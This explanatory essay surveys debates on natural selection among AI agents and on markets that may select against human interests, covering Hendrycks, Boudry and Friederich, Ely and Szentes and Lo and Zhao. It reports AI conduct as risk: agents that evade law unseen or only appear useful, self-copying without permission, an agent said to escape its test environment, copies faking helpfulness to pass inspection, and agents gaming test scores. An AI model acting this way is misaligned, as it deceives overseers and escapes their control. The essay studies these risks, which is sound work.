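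He considers it a harder problem when good values are themselves a handicap. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning most of a galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would refuse, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly sign a treaty against such waste. An AI with locust-like values would burn the galaxy and have no reason to sign, because the treaty would forbid what it values.

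Carlsmith also gives less exotic examples. An agent may lose to less constrained rivals because it refuses to lie or steal, must protect fragile humans, or stops to consider whether its plan causes suffering. Market democracies have done well over the past century, but he warns that this is a small sample of the possible ways to organise a society.

Well-meaning competitors can't remove this kind of handicap by agreeing among themselves. Someone has to prevent more ruthless competitors from arising or stop them from growing. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because the power to do this could also produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of such control, at least against locusts.

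The locust works better as a counterexample than as a forecast. In the questions after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that his choice of rival was a little unfair, because he could pick any possible value system. Nobody has shown that competition would produce this one. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

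An audience member asked why competition should erode goodness when markets reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to demand in proportion to the resources behind it. In the last row of the table, people hold only 1 percent of the wealth, so most production might be for someone else. But human wealth would also be 130 times what it was at the start, and firms would have good reason to serve a market that large. The danger is greater for goods that use a lot of land or energy, because people would have to bid for these against whoever holds the other 99 percent.

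### Whether careful owners can keep what they hold

Locusts matter much less if they cannot take what belongs to others. In a comment under Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that conflict in space favours the defender at about 80 percent. On that estimate, we would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value by leaving locusts entirely unchecked. Places in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could defend a place with a small fraction of its resources, and an attacker would need far more to dislodge them.

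The commenter also gave the counterargument that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, which would force owners to choose between efficiency and safety. Another worry is a destructive chain reaction such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter guessed a 40 percent chance that someone could trigger it. These figures are informed guesses at best, because there has never been a war over a star system.

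If defence has a strong advantage, early ownership matters a great deal. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that strong defence could make a balance of power permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that the first owners of star systems could in principle hold them indefinitely. Later trades and gifts might change who owns what, but the starting allocation would still largely determine the result. People who claimed a large share before the competition began could keep it without being especially ruthless or quick.

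Defence protects what people already own, but it does not stop others from acquiring more. According to *how to make the future better*, a country or company that seized unclaimed resources within the solar system might gain a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could then outgrow everyone else without attacking them. They would keep all their property, but their share of the total would fall almost to nothing.

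On Earth, owners rely mostly on law to protect their property. A family can refuse to sell its land however rich the bidders become, as long as the courts uphold its title and taxes don't force a sale. Whether people can keep what they own therefore depends partly on who controls the courts and sets the taxes.

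## Natural selection among AI agents

Premise 2 holds that firms, states and agents that do not keep humans in their roles outcompete those that do. Some writers expect the same pressure to change AI agents through natural selection. Agents with traits that help them spread would become more common, whether or not those traits are good for people.

### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their successors must resemble them, and some variants must survive longer or multiply faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software.

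Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. AI agents vary because companies run different models and give them different goals, tools and limits. Successors resemble their predecessors when a company copies an agent, adjusts it or imitates a rival's. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse older designs and data. Some agents spread faster because customers buy more of them.

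Inheritance can work in more ways in software than in animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates selection among existing agents from two other processes. In one, later agents inherit what earlier agents learned, and in the other, agents decide for themselves where to focus their search for improvements.

The Price equation describes how selection and other changes combine:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

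Here z is how much of a trait an individual has, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures changes in the trait between individuals and their successors, such as those from copying errors or deliberate redesign.

Suppose a company runs ten sales agents, and five of them exaggerate. The exaggerating agents sell more, so the company replaces each of them with three copies and each honest agent with one. Now 15 of the 20 agents exaggerate, and selection has raised the proportion from 50 to 75 percent. If engineers correct five of the 15 while copying them, the correction cancels the effect of selection and the proportion stays at 50 percent. Much of the dispute over AI evolution is about whether people will choose and correct their agents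 well enough to keep harmful traits rare.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

Hendrycks thinks that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an individual spread, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require malice or planning. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that unknowingly makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly, even if it has no goal that concerns that person.

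He supports the first premise by saying that competition pushes companies to hand over decisions to AI and that they will copy whichever designs work best. Software generations can also be so short that millions might pass within a human lifetime. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, the original programmers' intentions matter less.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already caused people to lose some control. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and was stronger and more versatile but harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted. Developers accepted less transparent systems because they performed better.

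To support the second premise, he compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It should therefore do better on average, and more companies will copy it. An agent that is deeply embedded in a firm's daily operations is hard to switch off, so it is more likely to still be running next year than one that is easy to remove. An agent that only appears useful may also keep its place as easily as one that is useful.

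Animals evolve to help each other, mostly when they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that this will protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are. He also thinks it is not enough for some developers to build considerate agents, because others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this by suppressing the competition.

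The comparison between the two rules is weaker than it looks. Extra options help an agent only if it uses them well, and its owner may face fines or lawsuits when it misjudges the risk. Some customers will also pay more for an agent they can trust. Under the Price equation, lawbreaking spreads only if lawbreaking agents leave more successors, which depends on who decides which agents to copy.

### Agents as domestic animals

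In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies resemble their parents, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. As a result, many breeds are meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich call an animal population domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it later escapes that control. By this definition, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. For example, GPT-5 came from developers' decisions, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

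Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning that includes breeding to show that AI systems evolve, but relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses, to predict that they will become selfish. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

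AI development differs from evolution in the wild in other ways besides breeding by people. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once, with some idea of what the change will do. Companies also borrow features from each other, so an AI system may have many "parents" in rival product lines. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make natural selection a poorer guide to what AI systems will become.

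A harder question for them is whether competition forces breeders to choose badly. They answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and failures can be ruinous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

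Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail, while general-purpose AI can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand little of what happens inside AI models, although breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The aviation example is also limited because passengers who choose a safe airline are protecting themselves, while the buyer of an AI agent may not care what it does to a stranger.

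Boudry and Friederich conclude only that ordinary market competition does not by default lead to AI systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. They agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous if this did happen. They also accept that domesticated AI can be unsafe, since people have bred vicious dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

One objection is that a clever agent could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the agent is already selfish, when the argument was supposed to explain how it became so. This reply seems too quick, because a company that keeps whichever agents score best on a test will favour agents that do well on the test and badly elsewhere, even if none of them started with a selfish goal. But Boudry and Friederich are right that if deceptiveness built up gradually,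 designers would have many chances to notice and correct it.

### How breeders could lose control

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Simulations of ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating and parasitism, even among very simple programs. One example is Tierra, a contained digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

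They think the first kind of scenario could turn into the second. People bred farm animals for traits such as milk or meat, which have little to do with the ability to escape. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help an agent deceive people and get around their controls. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but weaker evidence about agents that can write code and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

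Müller and his co-authors also doubt that one careful breeder will be in charge. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and modify it. The company may select for docility, but a social platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that varied breeders should produce varied agents instead of one ruthless type. He compares the harmful products to cigarettes, whose makers designed them to be addictive. He is right that this harm comes from human choices, but people can still lose work or money because of those choices.

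Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can test increasingly complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders had the same problem. But a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, while a rare fault in a popular AI model could be present in every copy.

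Another danger is that imperfect limits on AI reproduction would favour whichever systems could get around them, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Antibiotics similarly kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

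Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks it will probably appear at some point. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping the defenders. That comparison may be too reassuring, because a feral agent that could improve its own code would not need people to write new versions of it. Most computer viruses do, as he and Friederich noted earlier, because they copy themselves without mutating.

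Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes uncontrolled evolution possible. A reader of Boudry's essay also pointed to an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Such an escape weakens the claim that AI is fully domesticated. Natural selection would also require escaped agents to make varied copies of themselves, some of which lasted longer than others. Another reader noted that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped agents might stay docile for a while.

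The two sides disagree less about policy than about timing. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks current AI is much further from a Darwinian regime than Müller and colleagues think it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

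Boudry and Friederich add that superintelligent AI would probably plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This might make ruthless agents less likely, but people would still have lost control over which traits AI systems develop.

### An experiment with arithmetic agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how selection affects a population of AI agents. Each market had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before its task. In each round, all the agents had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

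Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined them 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the researchers replaced it. They picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and Claude rewrote the parent's prompt with some variation for the new agent. Neither Claude nor the agents knew the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so the agents could not have been scheming to beat the market.

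In a neutral condition without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. Any consistent change in this group would come from the rewriting, which is the second term of the Price equation, not from selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
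|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why the markets moved in opposite directions. Where the researchers fined errors, an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. Where they charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in its fifth. An agent that wrote 160 tokens per round lost 60 units each round and lasted until its seventeenth, so it had much more time to become a parent.

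In eight of the ten token markets, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy markets included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

Selection may explain only part of the rise in accuracy in the market with fines. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, and this was about half the rise seen with fines. The neutral change was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but rewriting may tend to make prompts more careful. Selection still had an effect, since accuracy ended significantly higher with fines than without them. The collapse in accuracy in the token market is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy drifted upwards in the neutral condition.

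Accuracy collapsed even though the researchers did not penalize it, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause. Language models do long calculations better when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Similarly, when poultry breeders selected chickens for fast growth, they also got birds with weak legs.

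The researchers controlled every step of reproduction, so these agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. They still became nearly useless, because selection can erode a quality that nobody pays for, even if no agent intends it. The agents were not pursuing their own interests either, which fits well with the title of a 2026 paper by Ramsey and Tao, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues count that paper among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. But their market with fines also supports Boudry and Friederich, since breeders who paid for the quality they wanted got it.

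The experiment differs greatly from a real economy. The agents only did arithmetic and never traded with each other, and the researchers imposed both the bankruptcies and the copying. The researchers also kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which few customers would do for long. The danger is greater where customers can't easily check the work, as with legal advice or a summary of a long report. Most importantly for premise 2, no humans competed with the agents, so we can't infer from the results whether selection would favour agents over people.

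Other experiments suggest that selection need not favour bad behaviour. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), language models played a game about giving to others, and the more successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not show whether these results came from selection or from a bias in how the models wrote new strategies. In a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues, agents became more deceptive as they bid for contracts, but through rewriting their own instructions rather than through selection in the population.

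### Docile agents can still displace people

If Boudry and Friederich are right, there is less reason to fear that markets will select for ruthless agents. But premise 2 doesn't require them. The ten parcel firms would prefer obedient agents, and their staff would still lose their jobs. The agents' obedience might even speed up the job losses, since firms hand over more work to agents they trust.

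Domestic animals illustrate how competition among AI agents could disempower people. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the weight of all mammals on Earth. Cattle are docile towards ranchers, yet they now graze much of the land where wild bison once lived. People who own AI agents are in the position of the ranchers. People who own none are closer to the position of the bison, although they can vote.

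Selection also acts on firms, because they differ in how many people they employ, they copy successful rivals, and some go bankrupt. Some firms that keep their human staff may still survive, or even outperform rivals, if customers pay extra for human service or the law requires a person to approve certain decisions. Customers can protect human jobs this way only if they can tell which firms employ people and can afford the higher price.

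## Economic models of markets that select against human interests

Customers can reward firms and machines that treat people well only if they can tell which ones do. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) formally models an economy run by machines in which this is hard to tell. The market ends up producing nothing for people, even though people own every firm. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that competition can instead favour AI systems that help people, at least while those systems need people to rescue them after failures. Rival AI systems do not make agreements with each other in either model.

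### Machines that make machines

The economy in Ely and Szentes has three goods: machines, electricity and consumer goods. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts one generation. The firm chooses how much electricity to give the machine, but the machine's software divides the output. Software with the setting h puts the first h units of output into new machines and anything beyond that into consumer goods. It also copies itself onto every machine it makes.

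The economy works best when h, the number of successors each machine makes, is exactly 1. Suppose a machine has enough electricity to produce three units. If h is 1, one unit replaces the machine and people get the other two. If h is 2, people get only one unit, and two machines now carry the software instead of one.

In Ely and Szentes's model, people own the firms and the electricity. They can unplug a machine but cannot rewrite its software. A copying error may give a few machines a slightly different h. If these machines multiply faster than the others, the original arrangement is unstable.

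With perfect transparency, buyers can see each machine's h, and every type has its own price. Machines with h above 1 can sell for nothing, while the others keep their value. A firm that ended up with an over-copying machine would lose money by giving it enough electricity to make more than one successor, since nobody would pay for the extra machines. The firm therefore gives it less electricity, and the over-copiers never spread. This protection requires separate prices as well as transparency, because if every type sold for the same price, over-copiers would spread even though buyers could identify them.

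If buyers can see nothing about the machines, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity, so any machine with h above 1 spreads. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines. Each has just enough electricity to replace itself, so no machine of a new type can make more than one successor, and any type that makes fewer dies out. People still own all the firms and electricity, but the price of both machines and electricity is zero.

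Hadfield and Koh describe this result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. That theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

### Why nearly perfect information is not enough

In the most realistic version of the model, buyers see a noisy reading of how many successors a machine made, equal to the true number plus a random error between −a and a. Ely and Szentes prove that even very accurate readings work substantially worse than perfect ones.

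When all machines make one successor, any reading between 1 − a and 1 + a is consistent with a good machine, so buyers pay the full price. A machine that makes slightly more than one successor usually gives a reading in that range too. Only a reading above 1 + a exposes it. Even if the market destroys all the successors of every exposed machine, the over-copiers multiply each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h)

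where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. As h rises above 1, the number of copies grows in proportion to the excess. The chance of exposure grows much more slowly at first, because only the most extreme errors expose a small excess, and these are very rare.

The table applies the formula to readings with errors of up to 0.1 in either direction. Small errors are the most common, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1.

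| Successors per machine | Chance of exposure | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

Reducing the excess from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the copying advantage tenfold but the chance of exposure a hundredfold. Because the advantage is first-order in the excess and the penalty is second-order, the advantage outweighs the penalty when the excess is small enough, however accurate the readings are.

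Over-copying may take over very slowly. If prices had no effect, machines that made 1.01 successors would double their numbers relative to the others in about 70 generations. With the readings in the table, this takes about 140. If the errors were ten times smaller, even the fastest-growing over-copiers would need nearly 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring therefore greatly delays the threat in this model but never removes it. Ely and Szentes give no time scale and do not trace how the economy would get from the good arrangement to the bad one.

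The proof also assumes that extreme errors are vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a reading would expose a machine with 1.01 successors 5 percent of the time. Its line would then shrink by about 4 percent per generation if the market destroyed every exposed machine's successors. The assumption is reasonable because real measurement errors seldom stop so abruptly, but the example shows that some imperfect measurements would still be good enough to make such a line die out.

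A more important limitation is that Ely and Szentes consider only equilibria in which every firm uses the same type of machine. In these equilibria, buyers ignore a slightly high reading because they expect all machines to be good. Once over-copiers became common, buyers might pay less for machines with high readings, and a mixed population might then persist. People in such an economy could still consume something.

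### What owners could do about faulty machines

Recalling faulty machines would not change the result, because under the formula, the market already destroys the successors of every exposed machine. But the result would change if owners reinstalled the original software on one in a hundred machines, chosen at random, each generation. Machines with 1.01 successors would slowly die out, since 1.01 × 0.99 is just below 1, and nobody would have to identify them. Larger excesses would need more frequent replacement, but the readings already expose those machines.

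Owners could also compare a new machine's software with the original, since a computer can detect a copying error even if nobody understands the code. If thousands of machines ran identical software, owners could average their readings, and an excess of 0.01 would stand out. Owners who did any of this would become what Boudry and Friederich describe as breeders, selecting with foresight instead of leaving the choice to the market.

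These remedies depend on having a trusted original. AI systems that keep learning, or that train their successors instead of copying themselves, change from one generation to the next even when nothing has gone wrong. Their owners would have to judge them by their behaviour, using the same noisy readings as before. The model is therefore more worrying when applied to AI systems that develop other AI systems than to robots that build robots.

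*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds to an earlier draft of the model and suggests other changes to it. One is to let costs rise as machines multiply. This might slow their growth, but the limited supply of electricity already caps their numbers, and over-copiers can displace other machines without the total growing. Another is to allow contracts that reward machines for good behaviour, but this would need a different kind of machine, because those in the model follow fixed software and do not respond to rewards.

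*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents whose objective combines their firm's profit with a score that the owner does not value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work. If agents divert a lot of computing capacity to the score, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

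This discipline works by cutting workers' wages, so it may not reassure them. It also has limits. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a shared disaster that would destroy profits but leave the agents' scores intact. A higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so an economy can get stuck with high diversion and high risk. When every firm pays to verify its agents' work, wages rise and part of the benefit disappears. Pinter still finds that shifting some spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off.

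Competition can also help users when AI systems have different faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models from rival drug companies, each biased towards its own company's drugs. The biases cancel out, and under certain conditions the doctor does as well as with a single perfectly aligned model. In the economy that Ely and Szentes describe, the faults that spread all push towards making more machines, so they do not cancel out.

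### Help as insurance

Lo and Zhao start from the possibility that real AI systems will break down together, which the machines in Ely and Szentes never do. Copies of the same AI model share software, data and infrastructure, so one fault could disable all of them. People might then choose to restore the copies that had been useful to them.

Lo and Zhao divide AI systems into lineages of copies that follow the same policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, every copy either spends some of its resources on serving people or spends them all on replication. Copies that serve people have fewer successors in normal times, but people are more likely to restore them after a shared failure.

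Suppose a failure occurs in one generation in twenty, and a copy that helps leaves 10% fewer successors. People restore every helpful copy and no others, and the AI systems cannot restore themselves. The table shows three lineages over twenty generations with one failure.

| Copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0× | 0 | Extinct |
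| Half | 1.9× | 0.5× | 99,000× |
| All | 1.8× | 1.0× | 71,000× |

The lineage that never helps has the most successors in an average generation, but a single failure destroys it. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a disaster matters more in the long run than a simple average suggests. Lo and Zhao therefore compare lineages by the average logarithm of their growth:

p × log(growth in a failure) + (1 − p) × log(growth in a normal generation)

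Here p is the probability of a failure. The lineage with the highest value eventually outnumbers the rest. In this example, exactly half of that lineage's copies help, because helpful copies insure the lineage against failure. In the model, the lineage need not plan this or care about people.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of copies that help in the winning lineage is

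p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In this formula, c is the cost of helping. The accuracy of people's choices is s, the probability that they restore a helpful copy, and they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The AI systems' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them, is k.

The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is highest when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The other two terms reduce this value because people may restore unhelpful copies by mistake, and a lineage that can repair itself needs insurance less.

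These deductions create two thresholds. With the numbers in the example, natural selection favours help only if people choose with more than 74 percent accuracy. Even if they choose perfectly, help disappears once AI systems' own ability to recover reaches 53 percent of what people can provide. If failures happen in only one generation in fifty, the thresholds tighten to 86 percent and 20 percent.

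Lo and Zhao assume that copies in a lineage act independently, so some can help while others do not. But copies of one model often decide alike, as Lee's pricing experiment showed. If all copies always did the same thing, the required accuracy in the example would rise from 74 to 88 percent, though above that level every copy would help.

AI systems could cross the self-restoration threshold in two ways. First, a lineage might develop its own backups and repair tools. Once a unit of resources protects the lineage more when used for these than for helping people, natural selection starts to favor self-reliance over helping. Second, the number of AI systems may grow until people's limited capacity to restore them is spread too thinly to matter, even if the systems get no better at restoring themselves.

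The insurance matters less if people pay for help. If helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources and people choose which copies to reward with 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of those resources is enough to make every copy help, with or without failures. Ordinary customers already provide rewards like this. The harder cases are benefits that no customer pays for, such as avoiding harm to strangers, and qualities that customers find hard to check.

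### Who pays for the checking

Accurate choices require someone to investigate which AI systems really help. That work takes time and money, but everyone may benefit from the better behaviour it produces, including people who never check. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and the usual problem is that people leave the work and expense to others.

Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of people, those who check and those who do not. If everyone benefits equally, checkers have fewer descendants because they alone bear the burden of checking. Their share of the population falls to zero, and the AI systems' help disappears too. If checkers get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but perhaps only if enough people already do it. A few checkers cannot raise the overall accuracy enough to produce any help, so they gain nothing from checking.

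Every company would prefer its competitors to fund safety audits, so each is tempted to free-ride. But auditing software is not an inherited habit, and people need not wait for evolution to solve the problem. Governments pay food inspectors out of taxes and could pay AI inspectors the same way. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change this result.

### When some help is too little

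Even if competition favours some help, people may need more of it. In the model by Lo and Zhao, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects become stronger as AI systems come to outnumber people. If those effects can grow without limit, the share of copies that must help is

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where each quantity is the effect of the same amount of activity. If self-directed activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good, a third of the copies must help.

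In the earlier example, suppose people choose with 90 percent accuracy and AI systems have a tenth of people's ability to restore them. About 26 percent of the winning lineage's copies then help, which is well above zero but below the required third. The AI population can also grow without human assistance, so the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

If the AI systems in this example could not restore themselves at all, about 38 percent of the winning lineage's copies would help, more than the required third. Even if too few copies helped, such systems could not drive people to extinction in this model, as long as AI's effect on human population growth has a limit. As the human population fell, fewer people could restore the AI systems, which would then decline after each failure and do less damage. The AI systems' need for people can therefore limit the damage even when it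 does not produce the kindness that Butler expected.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, all with AI systems that could not restore themselves, to see how often the winning lineage would help enough. It did in 2.4 percent of the combinations. The share rose to 36 percent when people also offered a reward worth a fifth of a copy's normal resources, and to 99.7 percent when failures were more frequent, accuracy was greater, help took fewer resources and the requirement was lower. These figures mainly show how much the result depends on the inputs. They are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows the realistic ranges for those inputs.

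### Why the two models point in different directions

In both models, people observe AI systems imperfectly, but the penalties work differently. In Lo and Zhao, every unhelpful act reduces a copy's chance of restoration, so a lineage that helps slightly less loses slightly more copies in a failure. In Ely and Szentes, buyers treat all readings within the normal range alike, so a slight excess brings a machine almost no penalty. A market might therefore do better with penalties that increase gradually than with a pass-fail test. But it would be hard to get buyers to impose those penalties while nearly all machines are good, because a high reading is then usually an error.

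The models are more alike in showing that machines' dependence on people does not necessarily protect people. In Ely and Szentes, the machines need electricity that people own, and any owner can unplug them, but owners cannot tell which machines to unplug. Lo and Zhao find that when people restore copies without regard to their behaviour, natural selection favours AI systems that do not help people, even if those systems depend on people completely.

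Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, examines a similar conflict between sending output to people and using it to expand. He asks whether rules about sharing and trading, built into AI agents, could preserve alignment. If so, people might not have to rely entirely on rewarding good behaviour after it happens.

### Control and the time available

Lo and Zhao also consider using inspections to restrict unhelpful AI systems directly. In one example, a copy has 10 percent fewer successors if it helps, 15 percent fewer if it fakes helpfulness and 20 percent fewer if it escapes human control. Inspectors misjudge one honest copy in ten, while fakers always pass. A penalty that removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's successors then favours genuine help. A weaker penalty leaves unhelpful copies ahead, and a stronger one favours fakers because it also falls on the helpful copies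 that inspectors misjudge.

If people later give up this control, the good behaviour it produced may not last. Suppose helping reduces the number of copies an AI system leaves by 5 percent per generation, and people restore copies regardless of their behaviour. Over 50 generations, the ratio of always-helpful copies to never-helpful ones would fall by more than 90 percent. Retraining can make AI systems helpful again, but only while people still decide which systems companies train and deploy.

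The process could be slow. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after control ends, AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach their long-run behaviour. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, which would give owners hundreds of chances to inspect and retrain their systems. If AI systems retrained and redeployed themselves daily, the same number of generations would take about twenty months to six years.

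## Lost wages and the claim that humans will own the machines

In Ely and Szentes's model, people own every firm and all the electricity. In reality, most people own far less and live mainly on wages. Their position therefore depends first on whether machines come to do most work better or more cheaply (premise 1), and then on who receives the income from the machines (premise 3).

### Why each employer replaces staff on its own account

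Each of the ten parcel firms would switch to AI agents whatever its rivals did, because the agents cost less than its staff. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) gives a reason why a firm might prefer AI even when the costs are equal. People who learn a valuable skill can demand higher pay, because other employers will compete for them. Suppose a law firm spends $40,000 training a graduate, and her work becomes worth $30,000 a year more. Rival firms can offer her most of that increase, so her employer has to match them or lose her. An AI agent cannot resign, so the firm keeps more of the return on what it spends on the agent, at least until the agent's supplier raises the price. Myerson worries that people will then have less reason to pay for their own education, and suggests subsidising education with a tax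 on AI.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many people expect comparative advantage to keep humans in work. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. David Ricardo made it famous in 1817 with an example of trade between England and Portugal.

Suppose an AI agent can write 100 reports or draw 50 designs in an hour, while a person can write one report or draw two designs. The agent is faster at both, but it gives up two reports for each design it draws, while the person gives up only half a report. The person should therefore draw designs and buy reports.

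If an hour of the agent's time costs $50, the agent can supply reports for 50 cents each and designs for $1 each. At those prices, the person can earn 50 cents an hour writing reports or $2 an hour drawing designs. Specialising in designs quadruples the person's income and frees some of the agent's time for reports.

The person still can't earn more than $2 an hour, because nobody will pay more than $1 for a design that an agent supplies for $1. If the agent's cost falls to $5 an hour, the wage falls to 20 cents. Reports and designs get cheaper too, so 20 cents buys as many of them as $2 did. Food and housing may not get cheaper, since they depend on land and energy.

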